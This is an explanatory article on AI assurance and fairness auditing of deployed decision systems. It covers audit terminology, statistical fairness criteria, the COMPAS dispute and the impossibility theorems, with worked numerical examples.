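# Assessing the Fairness of Deployed AI Systems in Assurance Frameworks

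## What AI assurance is and what it asks about fairness

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the way an organisation runs it, deserves trust. Banks use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to select benefit claims for investigation. The people affected can rarely examine the system, and often the organisation using it cannot either, because it bought the system from someone else. Assurance provides evidence that someone has examined the system and an account of what they found.

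Fairness is one of the properties an assessor may have to examine, and it is difficult to judge. An assessor can measure how often a system selects women and how often it selects men, but people who agree on those rates may still disagree about whether the gap between them is acceptable.

### From accountancy to AI

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. A company reports its own finances, investors want to know whether to believe the report, and an outside accountant checks it. *The five elements*, a summary from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), divides such an engagement into a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria to judge it by, evidence, and a conclusion. The parties are the practitioner who does the checking, the responsible party who answers for the information, and the intended users of the report. At least one user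 must be someone other than the responsible party, so a report that a firm commissions only for its own use falls outside this framework.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), which is guidance for organisations new to the subject, carries the idea over to AI and divides the work into three steps:

- **Measure:** gather data, numerical or otherwise, on how the system functions, along with documents about its design and management.
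- **Evaluate:** assess the risks and impacts, for instance against benchmarks in technical standards or regulators' guidelines.
- **Communicate:** tell people inside and outside the organisation what the work found, through reports, dashboards, public statements and perhaps, in time, certificates.

The guidance illustrates these steps with the example of a growing company that has built a system to sift job candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor measures the outcomes and finds that the system is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area. Home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the auditor treats the pattern as a possible source of bias and reports it to the developers with recommendations. The guidance calls this a bias audit, which is a check of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias.

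### Audit and assurance

An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Authors disagree about how auditing relates to assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish the two more sharply, drawing on business accounting. In accounting, they write, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they describe. Assurance also examines the processes that produced the records, so the practitioner gathers employee feedback, observes how the firm behaves and reviews its quality controls. Applying this distinction to AI, they hold that an audit looks for faults in a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the process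 behind those outcomes, from design onwards, and tries to improve the system along the way.

Other authors treat assurance as the purpose of an audit. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a "criterion audit", modelled on the financial audit, in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The audit produces a verdict, such as pass or fail, rather than the list of risks that a risk assessment produces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models, also defines an audit partly by the assurance it provides. Its auditors would examine governance and safety culture as well as the models, an examination that Kim and colleagues would call assurance.

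Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for much of what they call "assurance", a word they chose partly because "audit" sounds punitive to them. The choice makes little substantive difference as long as a writer is consistent, but it is more convenient to use "assurance" for the whole activity and "audit" for one of its tools, whether the auditor is examining a system's outputs or an organisation's practices.

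### Who does the assessing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the auditing field drawing on 152 survey responses and ten interviews, classifies auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. First-party auditors are the organisation's own staff, second-party auditors are its contractors, and third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with it. The standard example of third-party auditors is the ProPublica journalists who in 2016 analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending.

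These categories have caused disputes. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired two academics to audit its product. The resulting paper was peer-reviewed and appeared at a leading research conference, and pymetrics then marketed the study as a third-party audit. Many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored the paper.

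The term "third-party" has no settled meaning. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent even when the audited company pays the fee, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, and they point out that this is the norm in financial auditing. They have an interest in the matter, since they list affiliations with BABL AI and have performed such audits themselves. An outside auditor paid by the audited company can therefore be a second party under one scheme and a third party under another. The label is of little use to readers unless they also know who paid for the work and who could have stopped its publication.

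More independent assessors also tend to have less access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes what different assessors can typically see. Internal teams can examine the model and its training data directly. Trusted outside auditors get partial access under controlled conditions, and researchers or campaigners with no arrangement can usually only submit inputs and observe the outputs. So the people best able to find the cause of an unfair result often have the most reason not to disclose it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that first-party audits are seldom made public.

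### Bias, discrimination and fairness

People often use these three words interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows.

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "bias" to mean any systematic difference in how some people, groups or things are treated compared with the rest. In this neutral sense, every system that sorts people is biased, because an unbiased one would have to give everybody the same label. The report uses "unwanted bias" only for differences that nobody intended the system to have.

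In the strict sense, *discrimination* is a legal finding. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

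Indirect discrimination is an important concern for AI because other data can still reveal a characteristic that has been removed. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies. If more women than men in the sector work part-time, the model may discriminate by sex even if its data doesn't record sex. The same guidance describes a bank whose credit-scoring system tends to give women lower scores. This looks discriminatory, but it may be lawful under equality law if the bank can justify the system as proportionate. A measured gap between groups is therefore a reason to examine whether a system is lawful, but doesn't settle the question. The ICO also uses "discrimination" more loosely, for the adverse effects that result from bias, so it helps to check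 which sense an assessor means.

*Fairness* is a judgement about which differences are acceptable. ISO/IEC decline to define it because its meaning depends too heavily on social and ethical context, but they give two examples that show how it differs from bias. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but most people would call this fair as long as the university does not discriminate in deciding what is relevant. A policy of rejecting every candidate contains no bias, but qualified candidates would rightly think it unfair. Whether it is acceptable to treat people differently based on a characteristic can also depend on context. Sorting patients by age is good medicine, but sorting job applicants by age may be unacceptable.

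The UK government's fairness principle says that AI systems should not undermine legal rights, "discriminate unfairly against individuals", or create unfair market outcomes. An assessor cannot measure whether a system discriminates "unfairly" until someone decides what to count and how large a difference to tolerate. The government's 2024 guidance includes "Is some bias acceptable?" among its questions for a bias audit, and measurement cannot answer that question.

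### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Many of the systems that raise these questions give each person a score that estimates how likely some outcome is, and flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 loan applicants on their risk of default and refuses those the system flags. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 would default. Each applicant then falls into one of the four cells of the *confusion matrix*, depending on whether the system flags them and whether they would default.

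| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positives: 60 | False positives: 90 | 150 |
| **Not flagged** | False negatives: 40 | True negatives: 810 | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system flagged the person. Being flagged is bad for a loan applicant here, but good for a job applicant whom a hiring tool flags as promising. "True" and "false" indicate whether the system was correct to flag the person or not.

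The totals in the matrix give two rates. The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the system is predicting, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The *selection rate* is the share that the system selects or flags, here 150 in 1,000, or 15%. To examine fairness, an assessor draws up a separate matrix for each group, such as women and men, and compares them. The selection rate is easier to obtain because it requires only the system's decisions and each person's group. The base rate requires people's actual outcomes, which may be unknown. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

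The error rate depends on the denominator. The 90 people wrongly flagged are 10% of those who would have repaid, but 60% of those flagged. Statistical fairness criteria differ largely in which of these shares they require to be equal across groups.

### Why a system in use needs a fresh assessment

Before release, developers normally test a system on data they already have. The results hold for the conditions of the test. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on real cases, may change any of those conditions.

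A change in the population can make a larger share of a system's flags wrong, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bank uses its system in a region where only 2% of applicants would default, and the system still catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of those who would repay. Among 1,000 applicants, it now flags 12 of the 20 defaulters and 98 of the 980 others. Of the 110 people flagged, 89% would have repaid, up from 60%. In practice the error rates would probably change too, since the patterns a model learned in one place or year may not hold in another. ISO/IEC call this data drift.

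The threshold is often the deployer's choice too. A bank that wants to take fewer risks will lower it, which flags more people and changes every cell of the matrix, perhaps more for one group than another. ISO/IEC note that people frequently set thresholds by hand, so when a model updates itself on new data, the old threshold can stop being valid or start producing biased predictions.

The people who act on a system's flags can also affect fairness. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the model's output is only advice. An officer who accepts every recommended refusal for one group but double-checks refusals for another creates a difference that testing the model alone would not detect. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information even when that information is correct. Vadlamani and colleagues point to feedback loops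 in which users respond to a system's outputs, their responses become new data, and existing biases grow.

Assurance findings go out of date. ISO/IEC warn that a system that passes an audit can later drift out of conformity. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that auditors write down the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption fails. That timescale fits companies that constantly change their products. Findings about a credit model that nobody changes for a year will go out of date more slowly, though the model's applicants will still change.

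### Claims about systems and claims about organisations

Fairness is mainly a matter of the system and accountability a matter of the organisation, so assessing them takes different evidence. An assessor can test the claim that a hiring tool shortlists men and women at similar rates by examining the tool's outputs. To check that an employer has named a person responsible for the tool, the assessor needs a document or an interview. Evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other, because an employer can, for example, keep excellent records about a tool that treats disabled applicants badly.

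## The statistical criteria of fairness and why they cannot all be met

Most statistical criteria of fairness require some rate to be equal across groups. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system that satisfies some of the popular criteria must violate others, so anyone who tests a system for fairness must choose among the criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

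### An invented example

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags claims likely to contain an error, and its staff investigate every flagged claim. The office handles 1,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of group A's claims contain an error, compared with a fifth of group B's. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the claims with errors, and 80% of the claims it flags contain one.

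| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims left alone | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 80% | 80% |

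The true positive rate is the share of erroneous claims that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, so it equals 100% minus the false discovery rate.

The office could truthfully report that the system finds errors equally well in both groups and that its flags are equally reliable. But a claimant who has filled in every form correctly has a one in five chance of being investigated in group A and a one in twenty chance in group B.

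### Criteria that compare groups

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a claim contains an error, D = 1 means that the system flags it, S is the score the system gives it, and G is the claimant's group. The vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system flags a claim, given that it comes from group a.

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

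The formula leaves out Y, so the criterion does not depend on who actually has the outcome. It suits an employer who wants new staff to reflect the people who applied, or a regulator who distrusts the records of who was qualified. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending. The American four-fifths rule for hiring is a looser version of the criterion.

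The benefits office fails demographic parity because it flags 50% of claims in group A and 20% in group B. It could pass by flagging 500 claims in group B, but only 200 of those claims contain errors, so it would investigate at least 300 people whose claims were correct. It could also pass by flagging only 200 claims in group A, but 500 claims there contain errors, so it would miss at least 300 of them. Even a system that made no mistakes would fail, because it would flag 500 claims in group A and 200 in group B. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that many authors reject demographic parity because it ignores base rates.

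*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Applicants who would do a job well want the same chance of selection as equally able applicants from another group, and equal opportunity, defined as equal true positive rates, addresses that demand. The name causes confusion when a flag is a burden. In the benefits office, equal true positive rates mean only that the system catches errors at the same rate in both groups, which matters more to the taxpayer than to the claimant. Claimants with correct claims correspond to the able job applicants, and they want equal false positive rates. This is presumably why Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, while Hedden describes it as equal false negative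 rates, which is equivalent to equal true positive rates. Anyone who reads that a system "meets equal opportunity" should check which rate the tester compared.

*Equalised odds*, from the same 2016 paper, requires both rates to be equal:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The people whom the system's mistakes could harm have the most reason to want equal error rates across groups. Group membership should not change the chance that a claimant with a correct claim is investigated, or the chance that a claimant whose claim contains errors escapes investigation. The benefits office meets the second condition but not the first.

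*Predictive parity* reverses the condition. It starts from the people the system flagged and compares how many of them really had the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

The investigators would want this criterion because it makes a flag an equally good reason to open a file whichever group the claimant belongs to. The office's system meets it, at 80% in both groups.

*Calibration within groups* applies the same thought to every score:

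P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s

Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. A judge or doctor who uses scores to make decisions has good reason to want this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if calibration fails, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat the same score differently depending on the person's group.

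Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the office flags every score above 0.5, and everyone flagged in group A has a score of 0.9, while those flagged in group B have a score of 0.6. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the flags are correct in group A and 60% in group B.

Which of these criteria matters most depends largely on what happens to a person after the system flags them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. These pairings are sensible starting points, but if the second look is a painful biopsy, a patient might want equal false positive rates as well.

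### Criteria that compare individuals

A system can satisfy all the group criteria and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar people:

distance(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system makes each decision about person x, and d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the purpose of that decision. If two claimants differ by 0.1 on this measure, their chances of a flag may differ by at most ten percentage points. A claimant who asks why a neighbour in the same position was not investigated is appealing to something like this condition. However, somebody has to define d, and people disagree on questions such as whether a gap in employment history makes two claimants different. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that the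 2012 paper does not settle how to measure similarity in practice.

*Counterfactual fairness*, from Kusner and colleagues (2017), compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person:

P(D(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

X stands for everything else the office knows about the claimant. D(G←b) is the decision the system would have made if this claimant, who belongs to group A, had belonged to group B, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. For example, if belonging to group A affects where people can afford to live, the hypothetical claimant may have a different address. The criterion fits the complaint "this would not have happened to me if I were a man", which is how many people think about discrimination. To test it, an assessor needs a causal model of what group membership affects. Two assessors with different causal models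 can reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and they cannot tell from its outputs alone which of them is right.

An assessor cannot use the confusion matrices above to test whether a system meets either criterion. The matrices show how many people the system flagged in each group, but not how similar those people were or what would have happened to them in other circumstances. In practice, assessors mostly use the group criteria, partly because they can compute them from decisions and outcomes without examining the model's internals.

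### The COMPAS dispute

The modern argument over these criteria began with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It draws on a questionnaire that asks about matters such as earlier arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

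For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. Its journalists matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. Their published counts give the following rates.

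| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When the journalists counted only the highest scores, 8 to 10, as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rate for black defendants rose to about three times the rate for white defendants.

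Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and the 63% and 59% in the last row are close. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), argued that ProPublica's conclusion came from faulty statistics. They checked calibration instead and found that, at each score, similar shares of black and white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and confirmed both sides' findings. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs, but its error rates differed between black and white defendants at each of them.

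Both sides could claim to be treating like cases alike. ProPublica compared black and white defendants who had behaved alike and found that their scores differed, while Northpointe compared those with similar scores and found that they had behaved alike. These comparisons use different denominators, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, in its account of this dispute, defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged out of all those flagged, which is the false discovery rate. On that measure, the COMPAS figures are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so white defendants appear to be the disadvantaged group.

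The percentages deserve some caution. ProPublica estimated that about 4% of its matches between people and records were wrong, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important mistake in ProPublica's files for two-year reoffending. But the conflict between the criteria doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### The identity behind the conflict

The conflict follows from counting people. A group of n people with base rate p contains p × n people who have the outcome, and the system correctly flags TPR × p × n of them. The other (1 − p) × n people do not have it, and the system wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × n of them.

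By definition, a share PPV of all flags is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so the ratio of wrong flags to right flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It is also the second count above divided by the first:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published, with TPR in place of her equivalent 1 − FNR:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

For group A in the benefits office, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a claim contains an error. Those odds are four times as high in group A, so the false positive rate is too.

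Suppose the office decides that the gap is unacceptable and raises group B's false positive rate to 20%, while still finding 80% of the group's errors. The system now wrongly flags 160 of the group's 800 correct claims and rightly flags 160 claims that contain errors. Investigators will therefore find errors in only 50% of the group B claims it flags, down from 80%.

To avoid making group B worse off, the office might prefer to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. If it also keeps 80% of flags correct in both groups, the identity requires the true positive rate in group A to fall to 20%. The system would flag 125 claims in that group, 100 of them correctly, and miss 400 of the 500 errors. The office cannot make both error rates equal across the groups while holding predictive parity at a fixed level.

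Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ, a system with equal positive predictive values cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The identity allows slightly more than the two exceptions later authors usually give, which are equal base rates and perfect prediction. If every flag is right, 1 − PPV and the false positive rate are zero in both groups, even if the system misses people. An office that flagged 400 of group A's errors and 160 of group B's, and never flagged a correct claim, would meet all three conditions with unequal base rates. This wider exception hardly helps in practice, because such a system would be remarkable.

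The identity also explains much, but not all, of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but it was 1.9 times. COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which widened the gap. Its flags were slightly more reliable for black defendants, which narrowed the gap a little. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable once the tool met predictive parity, but it could have been smaller.

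Chouldechova then examines how unequal error rates affect people when a high score brings a heavier penalty. In her simplest model, defendants receive one of two penalties depending on their score, and the expected difference between groups is the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap in the chance of a high score. If a high score added ten months to a sentence, the COMPAS rates would give black defendants who would not reoffend sentences about two months longer, on average, than those of white defendants who would not reoffend.

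### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg and colleagues worked independently on the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold, and considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have the outcome.

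The two balance conditions are the score-based counterparts of equalised odds. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Let y be the average score of claims with errors and x the average score of correct claims. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

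- in group A, 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5
- in group B, 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. This requires perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for every claim with an error and 0 for every correct claim. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The simplest gives every claim the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but cannot distinguish claims with errors from correct ones.

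The theorem applies however somebody arrives at the scores, so replacing the software with a questionnaire or an experienced official would not avoid it.

Other pairs of criteria conflict for related reasons. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the office would flag 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Demographic parity and equalised odds can therefore both be met only if base rates are equal, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also shows, or if TPR equals FPR, which would make the system no better than picking claims at random.

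Smola and Smola prove the general version for scores. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these criteria: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in both groups. Flags can satisfy slightly more combinations than scores can. The office could flag 200 claims in each group and be right about 160 in each, which satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. It would then find 80% of the errors in group B and 32% of those in group A. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, by Defrance and De Bie, identifies the largest sets of common criteria that a system making yes-or-no decisions can meet at once, which is more useful to a designer than another impossibility proof.

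### Whether approximate fairness is enough

Regulators are unlikely to insist that two rates match exactly, so the exact theorems might matter less than they seem to. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that with slightly relaxed requirements, meeting several criteria for several groups is much more feasible than researchers had believed.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a system which nearly meets all three of their conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions, with either similar base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The two results on approximate fairness are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the conclusion depends on how large a departure from the conditions is acceptable. Suppose the base rates were 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, with 80% of errors found and 80% of flags right in both groups. The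 false positive rates would be 20% and 16.4%, a difference many people would accept. If the base rates were still 50% and 20%, but the system found 95% of errors and 95% of its flags were right in both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%.

In the second case, the verdict depends on the choice of tolerance. Greater accuracy shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but the ratio stays at four to one because it depends only on the base rates. An assessor who tolerates a difference of five points will pass the improved system, while one who insists that no group's rate exceed another's by more than a quarter will fail it. COMPAS was not close to either exception, since its base rates were 12 points apart and ProPublica found that its predictions were right only 61% of the time.

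Smola and Smola describe the trade-off between fairness and predictive power as a frontier. A designer can remove some of the information about group membership from the data and still keep some predictive power, but the further apart the groups' base rates are, the more fairness the designer must give up to keep the same predictive power. If the designer removes all the information about group membership, both overall and within each outcome, no predictive power remains.

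Designers can also give up one criterion to meet another. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to reach equalised odds from an existing score by adjusting the decisions, partly at random, without retraining the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that setting a separate threshold for each group can also produce equal error rates. Predictive parity then worsens, as it did for group B above. Where the groups differ by a protected characteristic, using different thresholds may itself be direct discrimination.

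Two recent papers question how the theorems are set up. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a weaker condition than calibration, which they call Spanning, and show that it is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. This resolves the conflict only if people who wanted calibration would accept the weaker condition, and a judge who needs to know what a score of 7 means might not. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour stays fixed. If people respond to the consequences of a classification, changing those consequences can remove the remaining conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. This approach seems more promising for predicting errors on a benefit form, which claimants can take more care to avoid, than for predicting a disease. It would also raise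 a new fairness question if one group faced harsher consequences than another.

### When the base rates are wrong

Both theorems start from base rates, which come from records that people made. ProPublica's data record arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem *label bias*. They write that police in the United States arrest black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, such as minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that black people pose. Many practitioners respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected, though there is no complete record of who committed which crimes to check that belief against.

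The identity holds for any set of labels, right or wrong, so it still applies when the recorded base rates are wrong. A system that meets predictive parity on biased records will still show unequal error rates on those records. The errors in the labels do change what the figures mean, sometimes drastically.

Suppose the benefits office has always examined group A's claims closely and group B's carelessly. Group B's true base rate is also 50%, but the office missed 300 of its errors, which are spread evenly among the 800 claims recorded as correct. About 15 of the 40 "wrongly flagged" claims in group B then do contain errors, as do 285 of the 760 claims that the system left alone. The true positive rate in group B is therefore 175 out of 500, or 35%, rather than the 80% calculated from the records. The system catches most of group A's errors but about a third of group B's, although both groups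 make errors equally often. The office cannot detect this serious inequality from its own records, which show equal true positive rates and equal predictive values for the two groups.

Adjusting the data so that the base rates match does not reliably remove disparities. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a result from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The conventional measures then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies. However, some recorded differences in base rates are real, and an assessor who assumes that all of them are false will misjudge a system that predicts accurately.

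### Whether error rates measure fairness at all

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further, arguing that even with perfect records, unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfair treatment. Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of violent reoffending and detains everyone above 25%, a threshold that fits a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. All defendants face the same standard, but false positive rates will differ between groups whose risks are spread differently, because each group's rate depends on how many of its members lie above the threshold and how far above it they lie. Economists call this *infra-marginality*. A fair standard operates at the margin, where the decision could go either way, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin.

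Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the drawback of requiring equal rates with the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Starting from a common threshold of 25%, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants at a risk of 17% and black defendants only at 31%. (The paper assigns the 17% to black defendants, which must be a slip, since it later calls the white threshold too strict.) The court would then detain white defendants who pose less risk than some black defendants it releases. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, as the paper supposes, those releases would mostly harm black communities.

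The model ranked black and white defendants about equally well, so poorer prediction does not explain the higher false positive rate for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants. They then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the ranking for black defendants was right only 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A developer can therefore pass a false positive test by making a model less accurate for the group the test should protect.

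*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also questions *anti-classification*, the requirement that a model leave out protected characteristics. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk of reoffending. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

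This is a strong argument against requiring equal error rates, but it depends heavily on the scores being close to the true risks. If the labels are biased, a single threshold no longer holds both groups to the same standard of risk, and unequal error rates may be one of the few visible signs of the bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that the costs of a decision may differ between groups, which could justify different thresholds. And the argument does little to help the careful claimant in group A, who still faces four times the risk of a pointless investigation. Even if nobody has treated her unfairly, the office may have good reason to make its investigations less intrusive.

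Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument alone. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then enter one of two rooms at random. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No predictor could do better, and this one does not use the room in its predictions. Hedden then chooses the coins so that half the people in each room get heads.

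| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The predictor is plainly fair, yet every rate except the base rate differs between the rooms. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers and satisfies only calibration within groups. He infers that none of those ten is necessary for fairness. Unequal base rates, the usual explanation for the conflict, cannot account for this result because the rooms have the same base rate.

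One objection is that race and sex, unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, affect where people live, how the police treat them and what ends up in their records. Hedden grants this, but answers that a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, presents a response written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. It argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints, so a conclusion about coins need not apply to people. Hedden also accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and he separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. An assessor who finds unequal error rates in a working system therefore still has a reason to look for a cause.

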